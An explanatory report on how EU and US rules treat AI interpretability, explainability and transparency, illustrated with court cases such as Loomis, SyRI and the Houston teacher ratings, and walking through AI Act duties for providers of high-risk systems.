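# Why regulators ask for AI interpretability, and what the EU AI Act and US executive action require

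## What do interpretability, explainability and transparency mean in regulation?

AI interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why an artificial intelligence system produced a particular output and what that output means. Regulators took it up because organisations now use AI to sort job applicants, score borrowers and assess benefit claims, and often nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can explain a given result. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which includes requirements on interpretability. In the United States, President Joe Biden addressed AI in an executive order of October 2023, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. EU and US officials use three related terms, interpretability, explainability and transparency, but not in the same way.

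Take a bank that refuses somebody a loan. The applicant could reasonably ask four things:

- Did the bank use AI at all?
- How does the system work in general? What data does it take in, what does it predict, and how often is it wrong?
- Why did this application fall below the cut-off?
- What computation inside the model turned the applicant's data into that score?

Transparency is a broad duty to disclose facts about a system, such as its existence, purpose, data, performance or limits, whether or not anyone understands its reasoning. The bank could state in one line of the refusal letter whether it used AI, and describe the system in general in a few pages of documentation. Interpretability concerns why this particular application failed. The applicant wants to learn, for example, that two missed card payments weighed more than a short employment history. Explainability concerns the computation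 inside the model, and is the degree to which somebody can give an account of how a system reached an output. Transparency and explainability overlap, because a general description of the system also contributes to explainability if it covers the mechanism.

A bank may answer some of these questions well and others badly. It could announce that it uses AI, publish the error rate and even hand over the model file, and still be unable to tell the applicant what went wrong.

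### Definitions in the US framework and the AI Act

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. According to the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency makes it possible to answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

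NIST's fuller definitions are less neat. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. Explainability is a representation of the mechanisms by which the system operates. Interpretability is the meaning of the system's output in light of the purpose it was designed for. If the bank's software gives an applicant a score of 540, explainability concerns how the software produced that score, and interpretability concerns what a loan officer should take the score to mean and why this applicant got it.

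Fifteen months earlier, in an October 2021 draft, NIST (2021) had defined all three terms differently, as matters of human perception: transparency is whether the output is enough to judge compliance, explainability is whether people can easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability is whether they can use the output to make a meaningful decision. NIST is now revising the framework again. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but that instruction does not cover these definitions.

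The AI Act has no equivalent passage. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the Act's 68 definitions, which include "deep fake" and "floating-point operation" but not transparency, explainability or interpretability. In July 2026, EU legislators amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They reworded the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company sizes, but did not define any of the three terms.

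The nearest substitute for a definition is in the preamble. Its numbered paragraphs, called recitals, give the reasons for an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. Recital 27 describes transparency as developing and using AI in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". It adds that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers (the organisations using it) should know its capabilities and limitations, and affected persons should know their rights. The legislators took this from ethics guidelines issued in 2019 by a Commission-appointed expert group, and they describe the guidelines' principles as non-binding. According to PANELFIT, a European research project that summarised the guidelines, traceability means documenting the data, processes and algorithms behind a decision well enough to find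 out later why it was wrong. Explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around a system, such as where to apply it.

Explainability is part of transparency in the EU text and a separate characteristic in the American one. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, found no clear consensus on these terms in the research literature and cites a 2020 survey in which a model is transparent only if it is understandable by itself. By that standard, a bank could publish every known fact about its neural network and the network would still not be transparent. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) found fundamental differences of this sort between research on explainable AI and the Commission's proposed Act, and argued for aligning the definitions so that engineers can put the rules into practice.

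The gap matters in practice because the binding articles rely on these ideas. For example, Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret" their output, but companies must work out from the context how much transparency is enough. Schnurr proposes reading the article at two levels. At the broad level, people understand how a system works in general, and at the narrow level, they understand why it produced a certain output. Disclosure can usually achieve the broad level, but the narrow level may require a different kind of model or special techniques.

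Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2023) make a more basic objection in *Reclaiming transparency*. They argue that lawmakers and scholars have changed the meaning of transparency by treating it as a supply of explanations. The company under scrutiny, usually the software's provider, decides what outsiders see, and nobody outside checks whether its account is accurate. If a bank gives a rejected applicant three reasons, for example, the applicant cannot tell whether they were the actual reasons.

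### Why a neural network is opaque

Some models have no such problem. Suppose the bank uses logistic regression, an old statistical method, to estimate the probability *p* that an applicant will default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as income or the number of missed payments, each *w* is the weight the model gives to that fact, and *b* is a constant. A loan officer can see the reasons for a prediction by looking at the weights. If missed payments carry a weight of 0.8, each one adds 0.8 to the sum and multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2 for any applicant.

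A neural network starts with the same operation and repeats it many times. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero) and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same. After the input layer, each number is a mixture of everything on the application form rather than a single item such as income or missed payments, and later layers combine these mixtures again. A missed payment may therefore lead to one applicant's rejection and barely affect another, depending on all their other details, and no single weight shows how much it contributed. A training procedure, not an engineer, set the weights by gradually adjusting them to reduce errors on past cases, so there is no design document that explains what a given weight is for.

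Anyone who has the model file can still read every number in it and repeat the arithmetic. Schnurr notes that the billions of parameter values in a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, specify it completely, yet knowing them does little to help a person understand it. People lack an explanation of the model that is short enough to follow and uses terms they already use.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle because companies have strong incentives to withhold algorithms and data they regard as trade secrets (Nannini, 2024, *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*). A court can order a company to disclose them, but disclosure does not make a neural network easier to understand.

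Engineers can avoid the difficulty by choosing a model simple enough to read directly, such as a logistic regression or a short decision tree, whose rules serve as the explanation. Post-hoc explanation keeps the opaque model and applies a second method to its outputs, for example to estimate how much each input contributed to a score or what change in the application would have reversed the refusal. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the internal components and computations that produce a neural network's behaviour.

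With a readable model, the bank can explain both why the application failed and what computation led to that result. Post-hoc methods address only the first question, and they do so from outside the model. Requiring readable models for loans may reduce accuracy, however. Schnurr regards this loss as typical, since complex models often predict better by capturing patterns that simple ones leave out. Nannini notes that researchers dispute whether the trade-off is inherent.

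### Four audiences

NIST recommends tailoring descriptions of a system to the reader's role, knowledge and skill. The loan example has at least four kinds of reader.

The developer of the scoring software needs technical detail to find faults, such as a model that treats postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. The bank, as the deployer, has to decide whether to buy the system, and its loan officers have to decide when to distrust a score. Both need to know what the output means and when the software is unreliable, but they may not need the mathematics. Recital 72 of the AI Act calls for high-risk systems to be designed so that deployers can understand how they work, in response to the "opacity and complexity" of some of them.

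The affected person wants a much shorter explanation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, suggests in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* that an explanation might give the main factors in a decision, in clear and simple terms, or the reason why a similar-looking case ended differently. It should enable the person to understand and challenge the outcome. A public authority must judge whether the system complies with the law across all applicants, so an explanation of one person's decision is of little help. It needs technical documentation, test results and staff who can read them. Nannini reports that legal scholars warn that strong transparency rights may achieve little if regulators lack that expertise.

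These interests also conflict. Companies worry that detailed explanations will expose trade secrets or help applicants game the system, and too much detail can make it hard for applicants to find the one fact they need for an appeal. Nannini reviews a proposal for layered transparency, which would give individuals meaningful information about a decision and give regulators and outside experts deeper access.

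### Binding regulation and executive orders

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without further national legislation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that made up most efforts worldwide to govern AI.

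How much the Act demands depends on what people use a system for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The newest ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026.
- **High risk.** These systems are lawful under strict conditions. Some are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III lists; credit scoring and CV-sorting software are examples. Others are part of a product that already falls under EU safety law, which Annex I lists, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery.
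- **Limited risk.** Disclosure duties apply, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **Minimal or no risk.** The Act adds no specific requirements for these systems.

General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have a chapter of their own outside this scale.

The bank's scoring software is therefore high-risk, but the main rules for such systems do not apply yet. Legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

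The Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A software company that sells a credit-scoring system is a provider and the bank that buys it is a deployer, while a bank that builds and runs its own system is both. Providers carry most of the burden for high-risk systems. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers anywhere that place systems on the EU market, as well as providers and deployers outside the EU if their systems' output is used there. For example, a Chicago company that provides credit scores to a bank in Lyon has to comply.

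Unlike the AI Act, an executive order is a directive from the US president to federal agencies, and it must rest on powers that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. It can tell agencies to write guidance, run tests or change how they buy and use AI, and the White House Office of Management and Budget then usually sends them a memorandum with the details. Private companies are mostly affected indirectly, as suppliers to the government or when an agency uses a power over them that Congress has already granted. A later president can revoke an order alone, whereas the EU needed the agreement of Parliament and Council just to move the AI Act's dates. But a president cannot use an executive order to repeal a duty set by statute, such as a private American bank's duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give applicants reasons when it refuses them a loan.

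## Why have regulators begun to ask how AI systems reach their outputs?

American lenders had to give rejected applicants reasons long before any of them used a neural network, and lawmakers assumed that someone at the bank knew those reasons. During the 2010s, schools, criminal courts and welfare offices began to act on computer scores that their own staff could not explain. Some people sued after these scores were used against them. Their cases, together with a political scandal in the Netherlands and an older puzzle in medicine, illustrate five reasons for asking how a system reaches its outputs. In several of these cases the software was fairly simple, as far as anyone knows, and was opaque mainly because a company or government kept it secret, so those cases are better evidence for requiring disclosure than for requiring interpretability.

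### A person cannot contest a decision without knowing its grounds

The right to appeal is of little use to somebody who cannot find the mistake in a decision. Teachers in Houston, Texas, ran into this problem after 2011, when the city's school district began to rate them partly with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a product of the software company SAS. The software compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

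Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error

Teachers with an index of 2 or more received the top rating, "well above", and those with an index under −2 received "well below". In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it added low value-added scores to its official grounds for not renewing a contract. It fell far short of that goal over the next few years, but it still moved out between a fifth and a quarter of those teachers each year.

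SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district never audited the scores. It gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, but an expert witness could not reproduce the results, even with far more access than any teacher had. The district also would not promptly correct a score that turned out to be wrong. It told teachers that changing one person's data would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter everyone else's scores.

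The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Texas law already gave teachers facing dismissal a hearing and the chance to cross-examine witnesses, but they could not cross-examine a secret formula. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas compared their position with that of two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeals court had held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute for retesting.

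The judge allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that they could not check their scores. He dismissed their claims that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". This meant the teachers had a right to check that the vendor had used the correct data and calculated the scores correctly, but no constitutional right to a good measure of teaching.

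The case ended before a final ruling. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to a union announcement republished by the education historian Ravitch (2017). The American Federation of Teachers expected this to end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The judge thought the proper remedy was to overturn the policy without making SAS reveal its algorithm, which stayed secret. An administrative court in Rome had gone further in March 2017, finding that a description of an algorithm's steps, without the actual instructions, did not effectively protect the people the algorithm affected.

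### Hidden discrimination is hard to prove

European law forbids discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity and sex, but the person who complains must first produce facts that suggest it happened. Someone who does not know that an organisation used an algorithm, or what the algorithm took into account, has few such facts. The discrimination may also be indirect. For example, a now-discontinued tool that assessed the risk of future criminality among children in Amsterdam used postcodes, which are often a proxy for ethnic origin.

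The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how long such a practice can stay hidden. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications for childcare allowance to inspect more closely. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, sometimes over a missing signature, and made them repay their entire allowances, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked for their files received blacked-out pages.

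In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later imposed a €2.75 million fine. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Much of the harm came from strict repayment rules and officials' own suspicions, which a perfectly readable model would not have changed. But the parents had no way to find out that nationality counted against them, and it took a regulator with the power to demand records to establish this.

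### A human overseer cannot correct what they cannot read

A person reviewing an automated score can only catch its mistakes if they have some idea what the score took into account. Governments often defend these scores by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. But in the childcare case, Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no information about why the model had selected those applications.

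The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the same difficulty in a sentencing case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe had designed to help prison and probation staff plan treatment and supervision. COMPAS rates the risk of reoffending on three scales from one to ten, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for refusing probation and imposed consecutive terms totaling six years in custody and five under supervision.

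Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the entry for twelve previous arrests, but he could not see how the program weighed them because Northpointe kept that secret. The two sides even disagreed about how the program used his sex. Loomis maintained that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers argued that it only compared men with other men.

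The court upheld the sentence, partly because the sentencing judge had explained that he would have passed the same one without the scores. But it ruled that judges may not rely on the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every report to carry written warnings that the company has withheld the weights, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities, and that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

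A judge who reads such a warning knows to be careful but has little help in deciding when the score is wrong. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the program in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the program did not account for. To recognise those cases, a judge needs to know which circumstances it already counts. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the Supreme Court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," yet it had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

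### An authority cannot verify compliance in an opaque system

A regulator or court must establish what a system does before deciding whether it is lawful. The Dutch government prevented this in the case of System Risk Indication (SyRI), which linked the files of several public bodies to search for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. A risk model gave each person points for certain indicators, with more points for less probable ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a threshold. Analysts then removed what they considered false alarms. The remaining people were listed in a register for up to two years, and no law required anyone to tell them.

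Civil rights groups challenged the legislation, describing SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning. The government answered that SyRI was a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies between existing files. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not tell whether the government's description was correct, because the state had refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that citizens might adjust their behaviour. The judges worked on the assumption that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation permitted it.

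Because of this refusal, the judges could not check the government's claim that inspectors had validated the model. They saw a risk that the system would make links based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background, particularly since the government had used it only in what it called problem districts. They could not determine whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. On 5 February 2020 they ruled that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

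The ruling left the government considerable freedom. The judges agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify linking files and declined to order the state to hand over the model. They also suggested that other legal safeguards might make up for a lack of insight into the model. They objected, among other things, that no independent third party reviewed a project as a whole before it started.

### Developers cannot predict how a model will behave in dangerous settings

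A model learns its rules in training rather than from an engineer, so some of them may be wrong in ways that only become apparent once somebody acts on its outputs. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which mentions defence and national security, gives this unpredictability as a reason for interpretability research. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the European argument concerns civilian hazards, such as a driverless car meeting a road situation that was missing from its training data.

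In the best-known example, American researchers in the 1990s trained several models to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network performed best, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. But another model, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

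Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment worked well. Using this pattern to decide who went home would have been dangerous. The researchers could not tell whether the neural network had also learned it, or what similar patterns it might contain, so they judged the network too risky to use on patients.

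Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution for each fact about the patient and adds them up:

risk score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + a few terms for pairs of facts

Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can look at. The curve for age, for example, shows how much each additional year raises or lowers the score. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque ones, and anyone who looked at the asthma term could see that it reduced the predicted risk. Doctors could then correct or delete that term without changing the others. This is the only case here in which the obstacle was clearly technical opacity rather than secrecy.

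### How the European Commission came to treat opacity as a problem

On 19 February 2020, two weeks after the SyRI judgment, the European Commission set out options for an AI law in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. The opening paragraph lists "opaque decision-making" first among its examples of AI's risks, before discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal use. The main concern was enforcement. Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann explain in a think-tank briefing, also titled *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, that opacity makes it hard or even impossible to trace how a system reached a result, which complicates checking whether it meets legal standards. On this view, Europe already had laws against discrimination and unsafe products, but authorities would struggle to apply them. The Commission also blamed complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour,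 according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Artificial Intelligence White Paper*.

The European Commission developed the argument in 2021 in the impact assessment for its proposed AI Act. The assessment identified six problems, several of which involve opacity. On fundamental rights, the Commission argued that people cannot defend themselves against a decision without relevant information, and that public bodies may be unable to give the reasons that good administration requires. On enforcement, it gave the example of a rejected job applicant. To find out whether the rejection was discriminatory, an authority has to determine how the employer reached it, but no general rule required the makers or users of AI to keep the records needed to do so.

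The Commission also had a commercial motive, because it expected mistrust of AI to slow the technology's development in Europe and make the European economy less competitive. It also saw a mismatch in existing law, which placed most of the responsibility for fundamental rights on the organisation using an AI system, even though that organisation often cannot understand the software without information from the company that built it.

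In explaining publicly why the AI Act is necessary, the European Commission says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision or prediction, so it may be difficult to assess whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in hiring or in an application for public benefits. This argument is mostly about discrimination. It also does not distinguish between secrecy and technical opacity, which call for different remedies.

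### The case for testing outcomes instead

Some critics think regulators should focus on how well AI systems work rather than how they reach their outputs. The philosopher Alex John London argued this in 2019 by comparing AI to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. They rely on evidence that the drugs help patients. By the same logic, a regulator should ask how often an AI system is right, for whom it fails and whether it improves on current practice. Requiring explanations could even do harm if it pushed hospitals towards a less accurate model that was easier to explain.

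COMPAS provides some support for this view. Northpointe never revealed the program's weights, but outsiders learned a lot by comparing its scores with what people went on to do. A study in New York found its accuracy satisfactory. In May 2016 ProPublica analysed more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Another study, which Justice Abrahamson cited, found that a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted new arrests just as well as COMPAS. From a list of the program's reasons, these researchers could not have learned how often it was wrong.

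Outcome tests have limits, though. The most obvious is that they can miss rare failures. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 300,000 failure-free trials under conditions like those in which people will use the system. Nobody can run that many realistic trials of a system meant for battlefields or power-grid emergencies. Each software update may also make earlier results out of date.

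Testing the pneumonia model on new hospital records would have wrongly confirmed that patients with asthma were low-risk, because they too would have received intensive care. Only a trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have revealed the error, and patients might have died in it. Drug regulators can accept an unknown mechanism because they normally require controlled trials, which measure what happens when doctors give the drug. A developer who checks an AI system against past records has much weaker evidence. The comparison with aspirin therefore works best for AI systems that have gone through similar trials.

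A good average does not help a person whose own case went wrong. Even if EVAAS had been right about 99% of Houston's teachers, a teacher whose file contained another class's test scores would still have needed to find that out before she lost her job. The argument from contestability still holds for this reason, and it is the strongest of the five where individuals are concerned. It requires only the data, the main grounds for the decision and a calculation that somebody independent can repeat. Providing these does not necessarily require understanding every step inside the model.

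The discrimination argument is only partly convincing. Comparing error rates between groups often detects bias better than inspecting the model, as the Broward County analysis suggests, and it can pick up proxies that seem neutral. But a single applicant cannot make this comparison, and a regulator can do so only if somebody has recorded the outcomes and the relevant characteristics. Disclosing the inputs also matters because people can object to them without statistics, as Dutch parents could have done had they known that nationality was used.

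Verifying a system mostly requires access to it. The judges in The Hague had neither the SyRI model nor evidence of its validation. An inspector with both could have settled much of the dispute, especially if the model really was a simple decision tree. With a large neural network, the inspector would have to rely more on test results, which can miss rare failures.

The argument about human overseers is harder to judge because it depends on whether people make better decisions when they see a system's reasons. Experiments have produced mixed results. An official who receives a plausible but false explanation may trust a bad score more than before.

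Outcome testing is weakest for predictions in dangerous settings, because the failures that matter most may be too rare or too unlike past experience to show up in a trial, or too dangerous to test. The demand for interpretability in the strict sense is also most convincing in these settings, because disclosure alone would not help. The pneumonia researchers could switch to a readable model with little loss of accuracy, but developers of large language models have no such substitute, so it is unclear whether they can meet the demand.

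## What must providers of high-risk systems make understandable under the AI Act?

Suppose a software company sells a system that reads CVs and scores each job applicant from 0 to 100. An employer buys it to help hire a warehouse manager. Six hundred people apply, a recruiter looks mainly at those who score above 60, and one applicant with a two-year career break gets 41. The system is high-risk because Annex III of the AI Act covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications". The software company is its provider, the employer is the deployer and the applicant is an affected person.

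The company has to make the system understandable to the authorities and to the employer. Article 86 gives the applicant a separate right to an explanation from the employer. The table shows what each provision would produce in this case, based on the amended text compiled by Osborne Clarke.

| Provision | What it produces | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | A technical file on design, data and testing | Authorities |
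| Article 12 | Automatic logs | Company, employer and authorities |
| Article 13 | Scores the employer can interpret, with instructions for use | Employer |
| Article 14 | Functions for checking, overriding and stopping the system | Recruiter |
| Article 26 | Trained overseers, monitoring and a notice to applicants | Employer and applicants |
| Article 74 | Access to documents and data, and sometimes to source code | Authorities |

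### The technical file

The company must write the technical documentation before it puts the system on the market, keep it up to date and hold it for ten years. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. Several entries concern how the system reaches its outputs: "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The company must also describe where the training data came from and how it was labelled, include signed and dated test reports, and state how accurate the system is for particular groups of people.

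For the CV system, the most revealing entry may be the one that states what the system optimises for. If the company trained the model on past hiring decisions, a high score means that a CV resembles those of people recruiters hired before, not that the applicant will do the job well. An inspector could learn this from a page of plain text, even if the model is a neural network whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

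The entry on parameters is harder to complete. A list of weights would be enough for a logistic regression but would explain little about a large network, so the company might instead offer an estimate from a post-hoc method. Annex IV does not specify which of the two the company must provide, and its entries apply only "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

Small and medium-sized companies may provide these details on a simplified form. The Digital Omnibus extended that option to "small mid-caps", which are companies slightly too large to meet the EU's definition of a medium-sized business.

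Before the CV system goes on sale, the company checks its own documentation against the legal requirements and declares that the system complies. This procedure is called internal control, and no outside body checks the documentation. According to the preamble of the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which outside assessors play a role.

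Article 11 also doesn't give the employer a right to see the file. Schnurr notes that the company has to share only selected parts of this information with deployers. A shorter document is easier to use and protects trade secrets that detailed test data might reveal. But he warns that a summary must keep enough detail for deployers to draw useful conclusions.

### Logs

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor how the system works in practice. The article lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as when each use started and ended and who verified a match, but has no such list for CV screening.

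A useful log would contain the CV, the model version, the score and whether the recruiter overrode it. Someone independent could then repeat the calculation, which the Houston teachers could not do. But the company could argue that a sparser log is enough. Even a complete log would show that version 3.2 gave the applicant 41 on a certain date, but not how the career break affected the score.

The employer must keep any logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. If an applicant complains in the eighth month, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

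### Instructions for use

Article 13(1), the central requirement, says providers must design and develop high-risk systems whose operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The systems must also be transparent enough for providers and deployers to meet their other obligations. Article 13(2) requires the instructions for use to be "concise, complete, correct and clear".

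Under Article 13(3), the instructions must always include the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures for human oversight. The entries closest to interpretability are required only "where applicable". These cover the system's ability "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output" and information that helps deployers interpret the output. Performance for specific groups of people is required only "when appropriate".

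A company whose system has no explanation feature can therefore argue that it has nothing to report under the first of these entries. The qualifier suggests that legislators expected some high-risk systems to lack such a feature.

In the CV example, the provider might state in the instructions that the score measures resemblance to past hires, that the system agreed with experienced recruiters in 85% of test cases, and that it is less reliable for people with long career breaks. The 85% would measure agreement with recruiters, including any prejudices they have. Schnurr uses hiring as an example of how hard accuracy can be to define, because it is unclear from whose perspective, and on what basis, a candidate is the right choice.

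Schnurr proposes building the instructions on model cards, short documents in which many developers already describe a model's intended use, training data, test results and limits. He would extend them to cover the whole product, because the product's other software can also change the result. For example, the CV product might discard files it cannot open before the model scores anything, and a description of the model alone would leave this out. He also recommends that each new version come with a list of changes, including changes in known risks.

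### The recruiter and the employer

Article 14 requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The company can build oversight measures into the software where technically feasible, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both.

The provider must enable the person overseeing the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. The provider must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and enable them "to correctly interpret" the output. The article gives the available interpretation tools as an example of what to consider.

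To meet these duties, the recruiter's software might include a note on what the score measures, a warning beside the kinds of CV the model handles badly, and buttons for overriding a score or switching off the ranking. Where explanations are hard to provide or do little to reduce the risk, Schnurr suggests showing the system's uncertainty instead. If the software showed "41, plus or minus 20", the recruiter would know that the applicant might belong above the cut-off of 60, but not the reason for the score.

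The word "correctly" in Article 14 adds to what Article 13 requires. A recruiter misreads a score of 41 if they take it to mean that the candidate has a 41% chance of doing the job well. If the screen's design encourages that mistake, the company will find it hard to argue that it has met Article 14, even if page 30 of the manual defines the score correctly.

Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that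 they are subject to the system. Before using such a system in the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

The Digital Omnibus weakened a more general duty. Companies using any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Legislators kept the stricter rule for people who oversee high-risk systems.

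These duties would have changed some of what happened in the Dutch childcare scandal, where officials reviewed high-risk applications without being told why the model had selected them. Under Article 14, the officials would at least have needed to know how to read a risk score. They might still not have learned that nationality raised a particular family's score, because the article does not expressly require reasons for each case.

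An employer can also become a provider without developing any software if it puts its own name on a high-risk system (unless a contract allocates the duties differently), substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider by changing the chatbot's purpose. It would then need a technical file for the system, even though it did not build the underlying model.

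The chatbot's original provider must normally give the employer documentation, information about known failure modes, and technical access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence to that effect in the chatbot's terms could leave the employer unable to comply, and the employer would then have to use a different tool.

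### What authorities may inspect

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law. Under Article 74, a provider must give them full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires. They can ask for remote access, for instance through a programming interface.

Source code is harder to obtain. An authority must make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system complies. It must also have first exhausted tests and audits based on the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient. It must keep what it learns confidential.

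Source code may be of limited use for understanding a neural network, because it specifies how to train and run the model, while the learned weights determine which applicants get high scores. Annex VII, which governs outside assessment before sale, explicitly lets assessors see a trained model and its relevant parameters as a last resort. Article 74(13) mentions only source code, so a company could dispute whether it covers weights. Authorities keep their general powers under EU product law, and with a working copy of the system they could run tests, such as submitting the same CV with and without a career break.

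The judges in the SyRI case had none of this access because the Dutch state refused to disclose its model. Under Article 74, a provider could not refuse an authority that met the conditions. The applicant would benefit only indirectly, because the article does not let her inspect anything herself.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive power to supervise most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. If the CV system is one of these, the AI Office supervises it instead of a national authority. The Office can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". If the CV company uses another company's model and a national authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, the authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what the Office considers relevant.

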